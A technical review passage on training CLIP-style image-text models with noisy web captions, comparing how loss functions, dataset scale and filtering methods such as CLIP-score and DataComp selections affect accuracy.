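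A larger image encoder raised the average from 0.438 to 0.457. Wang and colleagues also removed the most memorised pairs and retrained. Removing up to 100 improved the image encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, but somewhere between 400 and 800 the benefit disappeared and removing random pairs worked better. They suspect that the first pairs removed mostly have wrong captions, while later ones are unusual but correct pairs, which a model needs.

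Memorisation was stronger in the text encoder than in the image encoder, which fits a later result. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 combinations of image and text encoder on Conceptual Captions and on a related set of 12 million pairs. For most image encoders, zero-shot scores rose with the size of the text encoder, peaked and then fell. With a standard image encoder and the larger dataset, cutting the text encoder from 63 million parameters to 18 million raised the average score slightly, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Applying stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the text encoder also removed the decline. Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting but did not check whether wrong captions caused it.

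Overfitting happens on fairly clean data too. Jia and colleagues found that a large version of ALIGN did worse than a small one when both were trained on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, with image-to-text R@1 of 18.9% against 22.1%. On the full 1.8 billion pairs, larger encoders generally gave better results. A model trained on each wrong pair about 12 times among billions of others has much less opportunity to memorise it than one trained on it 100 times.

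### Experiments with shuffled captions

The most direct way to test tolerance of wrong captions is to corrupt a known share of them. *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* (2023) did this while fine-tuning a CLIP model on MS-COCO, and compared CLIP's loss with a *triplet loss*, which uses only the most similar wrong item instead of the whole batch. *ReCon* (2025) also fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with shuffled pairs. The scores below are all for the same size of CLIP model and average R@1 over the two search directions. For *ReCon*, the averages are calculated from its separate scores for each direction.

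| Experiment | No shuffling | 20% shuffled | 50% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations*, CLIP's loss | 53.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations*, triplet loss | 55.2 | 51.8 | 19.1 |
| *ReCon*, CLIP | – | 18.1 | 9.4 |

CLIP scored 40.3 before any fine-tuning, so in the first experiment, fine-tuning with half the captions wrong was still slightly better than no fine-tuning. The triplet loss was the better choice with 20% of captions wrong but collapsed at 50%. When an image's paired caption is wrong, the most similar of the texts treated as mismatches may be the one that actually fits, and that is the only text the triplet loss pushes away.

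*ReCon* reports far more damage from the same amount of shuffling. Its row for 0% noise gives CLIP's scores without fine-tuning, so it has no model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison. The two studies' results probably differ because of how they ran the fine-tuning. *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* kept the version of each model that did best on clean validation data, which favours versions from before the model memorised the bad pairs. Outside such experiments, a clean validation set may not exist.

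Both studies fine-tuned a trained model on a small dataset, where memorisation is easy. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) came closer to the conditions of web training. It started with 10 million fairly clean pairs and gradually replaced them with raw pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as the raw share grew, but the models became worse at picking out good pairs as soon as a small share of raw pairs was added.

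### The sigmoid loss

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the softmax when they built SigLIP. Their loss treats each combination of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b))) ]

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 if image i and text j are a pair and −1 otherwise. The parameter t plays the same role as 1/σ in ALIGN's loss, and b is a learned offset. Almost all combinations are mismatches, with about 268 million in a batch of 16,384 pairs. Zhai and colleagues therefore start b at −10, so that the model initially predicts a mismatch for nearly every combination.

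Suppose the sigmoid loss is applied to the batch of three with t = 64 and b = −16, chosen so that a similarity of 0.25 means an even chance of a match. A wrong caption at 0.20 gets a probability of 0.04 and pulls as hard as it did under the softmax. But under the softmax, the wrong caption also increased the push against the text at 0.25 from 0.04 to 0.92. Under the sigmoid loss, that push is 0.5 whether the image's own caption is right or wrong, so an error doesn't directly change how the loss treats the image's pairings with other texts.

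Zhai and colleagues tested tolerance for noise by training models on 3.6 billion samples in batches of 16,384 while replacing images with random pixels, replacing texts with random tokens, shuffling pairs, or combining these faults. The sigmoid models stayed ahead of the softmax models as the corruption grew. This is the best evidence that the sigmoid loss handles noise better, and it comes from training at a realistic scale. But random pixels and shuffled captions average out, so the test doesn't cover repeated boilerplate.

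The sigmoid loss also clearly beat the softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000 pairs. SigLIP performed best at 32,000, while the softmax version needed 98,000 to reach its best result, and both got worse at 307,000. In a related experiment with a frozen image encoder, Zhai and colleagues ignored most of the mismatched combinations in each batch. Training on only the hardest ones almost preserved quality, even though false negatives should be most common among them. Training on only the easiest ones didn't work at all.

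False negatives can still make training fail with the sigmoid loss if the dataset has enough of them. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) trained on chest X-rays and their reports, where one patient's report can often describe another patient's scan. With a batch size of 128, results improved early in training and then declined, and with 1,024 the model performed little better than chance. The softmax loss failed in the same way. Training became stable at both batch sizes when a medical AI model labelled which sentences were compatible with which scans, and those labels replaced the assumption that each scan has only one match.

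*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss but also trains the image encoder to support caption writing and, in the last fifth of training, to predict hidden parts of images. In a final stage for the smallest models, a stronger model helps choose the more useful half of the candidate pairs (the more useful quarter for one size). At one common model size and resolution, SigLIP 2 reaches 78.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for SigLIP and 68.3% for CLIP. Because SigLIP also uses the sigmoid loss, the two-point gain over it must come from the other changes. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) uses the original SigLIP in its experiments because SigLIP 2's extra objectives would obscure the effect of the sigmoid loss itself.

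## What ALIGN and CLIP showed about size and noise

Noisy pairs are worth collecting only if their number makes up for their low quality. In 2021, ALIGN and CLIP reached zero-shot scores far above those of earlier image models trained with text. The ALIGN paper also measured how many noisy pairs are needed to match a set of clean ones.

### The scores in 2021

The retrieval rows below give R@1, and all figures are percentages.

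| Test | ALIGN | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, new classifier on a frozen image encoder | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet, whole image encoder fine-tuned | 88.64 | – |
| Flickr30K, image to text | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| Flickr30K, text to image | 75.7 | 68.7 |
| MS-COCO, image to text | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MS-COCO, text to image | 45.6 | 37.8 |

On these tests the two systems were less than a point apart, except in text-to-image search, where ALIGN led by 7 to 8 points. ALIGN reached 88.64% after further training on all of ImageNet's labels, about the same as a vision transformer trained on JFT-300M's labels (88.55%) but below the best method at the time (90.2%). Fine-tuning also raised ALIGN's MS-COCO scores to 77.0% and 59.9%, compared with 73.5% and 57.5% for Oscar, a slower cross-attention model.

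Encoders from 2025 and 2026 do much better than CLIP. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025), for example, averages 86.6% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-based robustness tests, about 12 points above CLIP's average on a comparable set.

### How many noisy pairs replace a clean one

Jia and colleagues drew random samples of 3, 6 and 12 million pairs from ALIGN's data and trained a new model on each. They also trained a model of the same design, with an EfficientNet-B7 image encoder and a BERT-Base text encoder, on the 3 million cleaned pairs of Conceptual Captions.

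| Training data | MS-COCO, image to text | MS-COCO, text to image | ImageNet neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| ALIGN, 3 million | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| ALIGN, 6 million | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| ALIGN, 12 million | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |

At equal size, the cleaned data gave more than twice the retrieval scores of the ALIGN data. Six million ALIGN pairs gave slightly lower scores than the clean set on all three measures, and 12 million gave higher scores on all three. Matching the clean set therefore took between two and four times as many noisy pairs. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of the data, ALIGN pairs would match the clean set at about 7 million for ImageNet nearest-neighbour classification, 8 million for image-to-text search and 9 million for text-to-image search.

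We can estimate the noise from this exchange rate using the rule that n noisy pairs are worth n(1 − p)² clean ones, where p is the fraction of mismatched pairs. If r noisy pairs replace one clean pair, then p = 1 − 1/√r. A rate of 2 gives p = 0.29 and a rate of 4 gives p = 0.5, so ALIGN's data behaved as if about 30% to 50% of its captions were unrelated to their images.

The true share of mismatches is probably lower. The estimate of 3% to 20% for CC120K would imply a rate of only 1.1 to 1.6, and the two datasets differ in other ways that favor Conceptual Captions on this test. Its captions had to share a word with a classifier's labels for the picture, and general words like "actor" replaced names. MS-COCO's captions also describe visible things in general terms, so a model trained on Conceptual Captions has already trained on similar text. An ALIGN text such as "st oswalds way and shops"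 may be accurate and still teach the model little that helps on this test. On the other hand, Conceptual Captions contains some errors, and the calculation treats it as clean.

Repetition may also have exaggerated the harm from noise. Jia and colleagues trained on Conceptual Captions for a tenth of the usual number of steps. With their usual batch of 16,384 pairs, that is about 1.6 billion pairs, or some 500 passes through the data. They don't give the number of steps for the samples of 3, 6 and 12 million pairs. If it was similar, the model trained on each wrong pair over a hundred times, often enough to memorise it, compared with about 12 times in the full ALIGN run.

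ALIGN has more than 500 times as many pairs as Conceptual Captions, so its size outweighs its noise even at the worst rate. If each pair is worth a quarter to a half of a clean one, the full set is worth 450 to 900 million clean pairs, far more than the 3 million that heavy cleaning leaves. Moderate cleaning might still help. With p between 0.3 and 0.5, a filter that removed only the mismatched pairs would make the dataset worth 1.4 to 2 times as much.

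### The last factor of ten

Jia and colleagues also trained a larger and a smaller model on the full 1.8 billion pairs and on a random tenth of them.

| Model and data | MS-COCO, image to text | MS-COCO, text to image | ImageNet neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (EfficientNet-B7, BERT-Base), all data | 55.4 | 41.7 | 69.3 |
| Larger, 10% of data | 52.0 | 39.2 | 68.8 |
| Larger, Conceptual Captions | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
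| Smaller (EfficientNet-B3, BERT-Mini), all data | 37.4 | 24.5 | 56.5 |
| Smaller, 10% of data | 36.7 | 24.4 | 55.8 |
| Smaller, Conceptual Captions | 22.1 | 17.3 | 48.9 |

With ten times more data, the larger model gained 3.4 points in image-to-text search but only half a point in nearest-neighbour classification on ImageNet. The smaller model gained less than a point on every measure. It beat the larger model only when both were trained on Conceptual Captions, which the larger model overfitted. Jia and colleagues conclude that getting the full benefit of a large dataset requires a large model, and vice versa.

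Each doubling of the data added about 8 points to the larger model's image-to-text score between 3 and 12 million pairs, but only about 1 point between 180 million and 1.8 billion. Most of the benefit of ALIGN's size therefore came before 180 million pairs, at least for a model of this size.

Both ALIGN runs appear to have had the same amount of training, since only the Conceptual Captions runs had a reduced number of steps. Each ALIGN run would have processed about 16 billion samples, which is about 9 passes through the full dataset or 90 through the random tenth. The extra data replaced repeats with new pairs, which were only slightly more useful than the repeats.

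A larger model helped about as much as the extra data did. The full ALIGN system, with EfficientNet-L2 and BERT-Large, scored 58.6% in image-to-text search, 3.2 points above the B7 model trained on the same pairs, although it also trained for 20% more steps. An L2 model might have gained more from the last tenfold increase in data than the B7 model did, but Jia and colleagues didn't report testing this.

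### The same test on a different crawl

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide an independent check in *VeCLIP*. They trained CLIP models on 3 and 12 million pairs from their own web crawl at Apple, and on two cleaned datasets of about the same sizes, Conceptual Captions and its larger successor, Conceptual 12M. All the models used ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer.

| Training data | MS-COCO, image to text | MS-COCO, text to image | ImageNet, zero-shot |
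|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled, 3 million | 5.2 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Cleaned, 3 million | 13.9 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Crawled, 12 million | 22.6 | 14.2 | 31.1 |
| Cleaned, 12 million | 38.0 | 24.4 | 39.2 |

Training on 12 million crawled pairs again beat training on 3 million cleaned ones and more than doubled the ImageNet score. Part of the gain came from extra training, since 35 passes through the crawled pairs is 420 million samples, compared with 120 million for 40 passes through the cleaned pairs.

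The cleaned data's lead over crawled data in image-to-text search widened from 9 points at 3 million pairs to 15 points at 12 million. Lai and colleagues also trained on 100 million crawled pairs and reached 47.2% in this search and 58.6% on ImageNet. Drawing a line between the crawled results at 12 and 100 million pairs suggests that matching the 12 million cleaned pairs would take around 40 million crawled pairs in search and around 20 million on ImageNet. It would again take roughly two to four crawled pairs to match each cleaned one, with no sign that this ratio shrinks as datasets grow. However, 12 million pairs is less than 1% of the size of ALIGN's dataset.

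Lai and colleagues later improved the text of much larger datasets. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image in under 20 words, and a language model merged that description with the alt text. During training, they alternated between the original and merged captions.

| Crawled pairs | Image to text, alt text only | Image to text, both captions | ImageNet, alt text only | ImageNet, both captions |
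|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 47.2 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 200 million | 52.2 | 67.2 | 63.7 | 64.6 |

On ImageNet, better captions added 6.5 points at 12 million pairs but only 0.9 at 200 million, which fits the idea that scale makes up for noise. In image-to-text search, they still added 15 points at 200 million pairs and 13.6 at 300 million. Training on 100 million pairs with the merged captions gave better search results than training on 1.4 billion crawled pairs with their original text, which reached 61.4% with the same image encoder.

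The difference between the two tests makes sense because a model can name the object in a photo with only a rough link between a word and a kind of picture, which many bad captions together can supply. To pick one sentence out of thousands, it has to know how the details of a sentence relate to the details of a scene, and alt text rarely describes a scene in detail.

The merged captions don't show that scale was unnecessary, because LLaVA, which wrote the better captions, uses CLIP's image encoder, which was trained on 400 million web pairs. Replacing all the alt text with the cleaner merged captions also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 31.1% to 21.0% at 12 million pairs. Lai and colleagues suspect that the language model's uniform style made the data less varied, and that long captions are too unlike the short prompts used for ImageNet.

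### What the comparison of ALIGN and CLIP leaves open

The check at Apple supports the finding that a large raw set can beat a small clean one. But Jia and colleagues varied ALIGN's data only by random sampling, which changes its size and leaves the share of bad captions the same, so their experiments can't show whether filtering would have improved the full set. The DataComp benchmark later tested filtering on a shared pool, and filtered subsets beat the whole pool.

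Comparing ALIGN with CLIP, whose data OpenAI chose more selectively, doesn't settle the question either, because the two systems differ in almost everything:

| | ALIGN | CLIP's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1.8 billion | 400 million |
| Selection | Simple filters | Text queries with a cap |
| Samples seen | About 20 billion | About 13 billion |
| Image encoder | EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network | ViT-L/14, a vision transformer |
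| Image size in training | 289 pixels | 224 pixels, then 336 for one last pass |
| Batch | 16,384 | 32,768 |

ALIGN had 4.5 times as many pairs as CLIP but saw only about 1.5 times as many samples during training, and their ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.2 points. CLIP's balanced selection could have made up for its smaller dataset, both datasets could already have been large enough for the encoders, or the similar scores could be a coincidence of model design. CLIP's final training pass at 336 pixels alone raised its accuracy from 75.3% to 76.2%, a gain more than four times the gap between the two models. With the same 400 million pairs, CLIP's accuracy ranged from 59.6% with its smallest image encoder, a ResNet-50, to 76.2% with its best.

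ALIGN's lead in text-to-image search is harder to attribute to its encoder. Lai and colleagues report 33.1% on MS-COCO for OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, and 44.5% for a CLIP model they trained on 1.4 billion crawled pairs with the same type of encoder. Their model nearly matches ALIGN's score with a much smaller image encoder. The data probably explains much of the difference between the two CLIP models, although the training recipes may differ too, and nobody has separated the effect of the number of pairs from the effect of how they were chosen.

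OpenAI's own experiments on data were limited. Radford and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the 15 million usable pairs from YFCC100M and another on an equally large subset of CLIP's private dataset. The first averaged 29.6% across all the zero-shot tests and the second 30.0%. Their scores on individual tests sometimes differed widely. The YFCC100M model scored 48.6% on a flower dataset, against 21.7% for the other, but only 3.8% on car models, against 10.9%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of their dataset was its size.

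A ResNet-50 scored 27.6% on ImageNet after training on 15 million of CLIP's pairs, and 59.6% after training on all 400 million. This is only a rough measure of the effect of dataset size, because each run made 32 passes through its data and the larger one therefore also did about 27 times as much training. Later work on open datasets measured the effects of data, model size and training separately.

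### BASIC and the 6.6 billion pairs

*Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) enlarged the data, the model and the batch together. Its system, BASIC, used 6.6 billion image-text pairs, a model with 3 billion parameters and a batch of 65,536. It reached 85.7% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 9.3 points above ALIGN.

BASIC, not ALIGN, trained on 6.6 billion image-text pairs, and most of their captions were not alt text. About 1.7 billion pairs came from ALIGN's dataset. The other 5 billion used images from JFT, Google's private labelled collection, which had grown since its 300-million-image version. BASIC turned JFT's class labels into text by joining them with "and", producing captions like "dog and beach". The labels come from a fixed list of about 29,000 classes, so BASIC partly returned to the kind of supervision ALIGN set out to replace.

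Pham and colleagues first trained BASIC's image encoder to predict JFT's labels. They then froze it and trained the text encoder to match it, and finally trained both together on image-text pairs. BASIC therefore learned from billions of labels, though none were ImageNet's own.

Experiments with two smaller versions, BASIC-S and BASIC-M, separate the effects of the changes:

- **Data.** Adding the JFT pairs to ALIGN's raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points for BASIC-S and 5.8 for BASIC-M.
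- **Model size.** Moving from BASIC-S to BASIC-M added 11.7 points.
- **Batch size.** Increasing the batch from 4,096 to 32,768 added 3.7 points for BASIC-S and 5.3 for BASIC-M, although the models saw the same number of samples.

Model size made the biggest difference, as it had among CLIP's own models. The gain from adding data doesn't show the effect of quantity alone, because the added pairs used JFT labels instead of alt text. Those labels name objects, as ImageNet's do, and may have helped more on this test than 5 billion extra alt texts would have.

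Pham and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a contrastive model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs. Leaving out a small term, the bound is

Q₁/√m + Q₂/√(2B),

where m is the number of training pairs, B is the batch size, and Q₁ and Q₂ depend mainly on the networks. With a fixed batch, the second part remains however many pairs are added, which is an argument for raising both. But it is an upper limit, so real models may do far better, and it has no term for wrong captions. It can't settle whether a noisy pair is worth having.

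More data also didn't fix gaps in what the data covered. BASIC beat CLIP on 13 of 17 classification tests but scored only 40.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where CLIP's comparable model scored 88.3%. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of handwritten digits in both ALIGN and JFT. They also found that some models whose image encoder had trained only on JFT's labels failed completely on MNIST, and they credit the noisy web pairs with teaching some ability to read text.

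### Choosing among billions of pairs in 2026

Meta's recent work suggests that selecting data still helps with far more data than ALIGN had. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) began with more than 100 billion images and videos from public Facebook and Instagram posts. They report a final image-text set of about 10 billion pairs in one place and over 15 billion in another.

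They first took fewer pairs about common concepts and more about rare ones, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7%. In another experiment, they used an existing CLIP-style model to drop pairs whose image and text had a similarity below 0.25, and also added label smoothing. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%. Both experiments measured accuracy by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output with ImageNet's labels, so the scores aren't comparable with ALIGN's 76.4%.

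More pairs also helped. When Mishra and colleagues raised the number of distinct pairs from 1 billion to 5 billion while holding training at 500,000 steps, the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model rose steadily. Jia and colleagues had seen much smaller gains in nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet when going from 180 million to 1.8 billion pairs, but with a far smaller model.

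## Filtering the same pool in different ways

Jia and colleagues never varied how they selected ALIGN's pairs. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that isolates the effect of selection. Every participant starts from the same raw pairs, chooses which to keep, and trains a CLIP model on them with the same code and for the same number of samples. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the final scores comes from the choice of pairs.

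### The pool

Gadre and colleagues gathered image links and their alt text from every Common Crawl snapshot between 2014 and 2022. The largest version of the pool took shape in these steps:

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Collect links with non-empty alt text and drop repeats | 88 billion |
| Try to download a share of them | 40 billion |
| Keep the downloads that worked | 16.8 billion |
| Remove sexual, obscene and threatening content | 13.6 billion |
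| Remove near-copies of test images | 13.1 billion |
| Draw the final pool at random | 12.8 billion |

Software also blurred faces in the images, with little effect on accuracy. None of these steps checks the quality of the text, so the pool is much less filtered than ALIGN's training set. It still contains one-word captions, tiny images, boilerplate and text in many languages.

Gadre and colleagues argue against comparing datasets of equal size, because the size of the final set is itself a choice. The real limits on a dataset builder are the number of candidate pairs and the computing budget, so the benchmark fixes those two. It sets the number of samples seen in training equal to the size of the pool, so an entrant who keeps everything trains on each pair once, and one who keeps a quarter trains on each pair four times.

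The benchmark comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million pairs to 12.8 billion, and the two largest sizes use larger models. The smallest run takes four hours on one GPU, and the largest takes 81 hours on 512. The benchmark then tests each trained model on 38 zero-shot classification and retrieval tasks.

### Two ways to pick pairs

The most common filter uses the *CLIP score*, the similarity that an existing CLIP model gives to an image and its text:

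1. The model's two encoders turn the picture and the alt text into vectors.
2. Software computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
3. The filter keeps the pair if this score is above a threshold. Alternatively, it ranks the whole pool by score and keeps a fixed share from the top.

LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open image-text datasets, kept only pairs that scored above a threshold. Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025) give a threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M in *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*. Gadre and colleagues give 0.28 for LAION-2B, which also required English captions. In the earlier batch of three, the photo of a red bicycle scored 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with a wrong one, so a threshold of 0.28 would keep only the right caption. On DataComp's pool, the LAION-2B rule keeps about a tenth of the pairs.

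A CLIP score measures how well an image and its text agree, but some agreement is worthless for training. If an image consists mainly of the words "summer sale" and its alt text is also "summer sale", the pair scores high, although a model can learn nothing about visible objects from it. The filtering method T-MARS hides any text in the image before computing the score, so such pairs rank lower.

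DataComp's *image-based filter* selects pictures that look like ImageNet's, whether or not their captions match them. After removing pairs with very short or non-English captions, Gadre and colleagues used a CLIP model's image vectors to sort the pictures into 100,000 clusters. They then found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training photo and kept only the pictures in those clusters.

### What the filters gained

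All four models below have the same ViT-L/14 design, and each trained on 12.8 billion samples. The scores are percentages.

| Selection | Pairs kept | Passes through the data | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.8 billion | 1 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B's rule | 1.3 billion | 10 | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Best 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 3 | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
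| Best 30% by CLIP score, and image-based filter | 1.4 billion | 9 | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

Discarding 89% of the pool's 12.8 billion pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points, and Gadre and colleagues released the best-performing selection as DataComp-1B. A model of the same design, trained with the same computation on OpenAI's 400 million private pairs, reaches 75.5% on ImageNet. That is higher than the accuracy from the raw pool, which is 32 times larger, but lower than the accuracy from the filtered pool. The ALIGN paper lacked this experiment. The results contradict the strong reading of ALIGN's result, that enough scale makes selection unnecessary.

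Gadre and colleagues also drew random subsets of 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the pool, and larger subsets always gave better results, so the improvement from filtering did not come from smaller size. Large random subsets did only slightly worse than the full pool, much as a random tenth of ALIGN's data had, while small ones did much worse. When they filtered by CLIP score instead, accuracy peaked when they kept about 30% of the pool.

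DataComp also tested a "basic" filter much like ALIGN's rules. It keeps pairs with an English caption of more than two words and an image with a shorter side above 200 pixels and an aspect ratio below 3. At the second-largest size, with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, this filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 51.6%. Keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores gave 57.8%, and adding the image-based filter gave 63.1%. The basic filter's gain was about a third of the gain from that combination. For retrieval, the basic filter scored 48.0%, slightly ahead of the CLIP-score filter at 46.6%.

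Another filter kept only captions that contain the name of an ImageNet class. At the same dataset size, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 10 points but lowered retrieval from 41.9% to 35.2%, presumably because it removed captions about other subjects.

The ranking of filters was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 between any two sizes of the benchmark, and changing the batch size or the length of training hardly altered the order. The smallest size was an exception for the winning combination, which scored 3.9% on ImageNet there, against 5.1% for the CLIP-score cut alone. Each filter keeps a fixed share of the pool, so the combination makes nine passes through its data at every size, but at the smallest size that data contains only 1.4 million distinct pairs.

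### How strict to be depends on the computing budget

DataComp sets the training budget by the size of the pool, but a laboratory can train for longer on the same pairs. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) varied the budget while keeping DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs. After 128 million samples, a model trained on LAION's selection was 7.5 points ahead of one trained on the raw pool, averaged over 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on the raw pool was ahead.

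The cause was repetition. LAION's rule keeps about 12.8 million of the 128 million pairs, so after 450 million samples the model trained on them had seen each one about 35 times, while the model trained on the unfiltered pool had seen each pair three or four times. A model learns less from a good pair with each repetition, and eventually learns more from a mediocre new one.

Goyal and colleagues put this into a formula. A common rule of thumb for the error y of a model after n samples is

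y = a·nᵇ + d,

where a and d are positive constants and b is negative. The constant d is the error that would remain however long the training went on. The exponent b measures how useful the data is, and a more negative b means that the error falls faster. Goyal and colleagues let b shrink with repetition, so that on pass k + 1 it becomes

bₖ₊₁ = b · (1/2)^(k/τ).

The half-life τ is the number of passes it takes for the exponent to halve. A more varied set of pairs should have a longer half-life.

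To estimate these numbers, they ranked the pool by T-MARS score and trained models separately on each of the top four tenths. The best tenth had b = −0.18 and the fourth-best had −0.10. On a first pass, doubling the number of samples would cut the removable part of the error by about 12% with the best tenth and 7% with the fourth-best. But after its fourth pass, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best was on its first. By the formula, that implies the best tenth's usefulness has a half-life of less than five passes.

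The best cut therefore loosened as the budget grew. For ImageNet accuracy, the formula favours the following shares of the 128 million pairs:

| Samples seen | Best share to keep |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% |
| More than 350 million | Top 30% |

Goyal and colleagues derived the curves for the top 20% and 30% from the separate tenths, without training on the combinations, and then checked them against real training runs. Combining pools slows the decay because a set with twice as many pairs has four times as many image-text combinations for the contrastive loss to use, so the formula doubles its half-life.

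For that reason, raw data may start to win much later than 35 to 40 passes in a pool ten times as large. DataComp's results fit this, since the strictest combination lost only at the smallest size. Goyal and colleagues kept the batch at 4,096 pairs, and they don't know whether their estimates carry over to a pool 100 times larger.

Their finding makes ALIGN's filtering harder to judge. DataComp trains for as many samples as its raw pool contains, while ALIGN trained for about 20 billion samples on 1.8 billion pairs, or about 11 passes through its dataset. Keeping only the best 30% of those pairs would have left 540 million, each seen about 37 times. DataComp shows that such a cut helps when fresh pairs are plentiful, but it might have helped ALIGN little or even hurt it. Google could have avoided the problem by filtering a larger crawl down to 1.8 billion pairs, if it had one.

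Changing the selection between passes also limits repetition. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 130 million pairs that a filter had already chosen from DataComp. Training on a fixed random half of them gave 64.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while drawing a new random half for every pass gave 66.2% with the same amount of computation.

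Liang and colleagues also changed the mixture of subjects. They sorted the images into 50,000 clusters and drew

Sᵢ = T · cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α

pairs from cluster i on each pass, where cᵢ is the size of the cluster and T is the total they wanted. With α = 1, this is random sampling. With α = 0, every cluster contributes equally, which goes further than CLIP's cap of 20,000 pairs per query. The best value they tried was 0.2, which keeps large clusters larger but only slightly. Together with the fresh draws, it raised accuracy to 69.2%.

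### A better classifier is not a better filter

*Data Filtering Networks* used many CLIP models to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and trained a new model on each selection. A filter's own ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on the pairs it chose. One filter with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's models selected equally good data. Training a stronger model on filtered data and using it to filter the pool again may therefore not improve the selection.

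Yokoo, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge*, found the same at the smallest size. Each of their filters kept the top 30% of pairs. Filtering with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model they tried, led to an average score of 17.1%, while filtering with ViT-bigG/14, a far larger and more accurate open model, led to 15.4%. The best filter, the image-text model BLIP-2 fine-tuned on MS-COCO's human-written captions, led to 17.5%, compared with 16.4% without fine-tuning.

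Scores this low are sensitive to small changes. Yokoo and colleagues reran DataComp's own CLIP-score filter and got 16.6%, while Gadre and colleagues had reported 17.3%. Yokoo and colleagues claim a 6.6% improvement over this baseline, measured against their lower rerun. Against the published figure, the improvement would be about 2%.

A model that classifies images well can still be a poor filter, probably because a classifier only has to rank class names for one image at a time. A filter has to compare scores across images and give low scores to useless text that often accompanies a certain kind of image. A model trained on raw web pairs tends to score such text highly, as CLIP did with "Steam user avatar image". This would explain why a little raw data in training was enough to spoil the Apple team's filters.

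To build the best filter it could, the team then trained OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions and fine-tuned it on the training sets of MS-COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. Keeping the top 15% of DataComp's largest pool produced DFN-2B, and a ViT-L/14 trained on that dataset reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points above DataComp-1B. Applying the same filter to 30 billion more candidates and training a larger model raised accuracy to 84.4%.

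The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. Adding them to DFN-2B changed ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 81.3%. Adding them to a selection made by OpenAI's original CLIP gave only 77.4%.

### Circular filters

The CLIP scores used to filter LAION's datasets and DataComp-1B came from OpenAI's models, which were trained on the private dataset that these public ones are meant to replace. Two other filters relied on ImageNet, which is also the main test. The image-based filter selected pictures similar to ImageNet's, and the Apple team's filter was trained on ImageNet. A better ImageNet score could therefore mean that the filter had found more pictures like ImageNet's, with no improvement in anything else.

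Some of the gains were much larger on ImageNet than on the average of the 38 tests. At DataComp's second-largest size, adding the image-based filter to the CLIP-score cut raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points but the 38-test average by only 0.8. The Apple team applied its filter to the largest pool and trained a ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning the filter on the three benchmark training sets raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2%, while the 38-test average fell from 61.2% to 60.9%.

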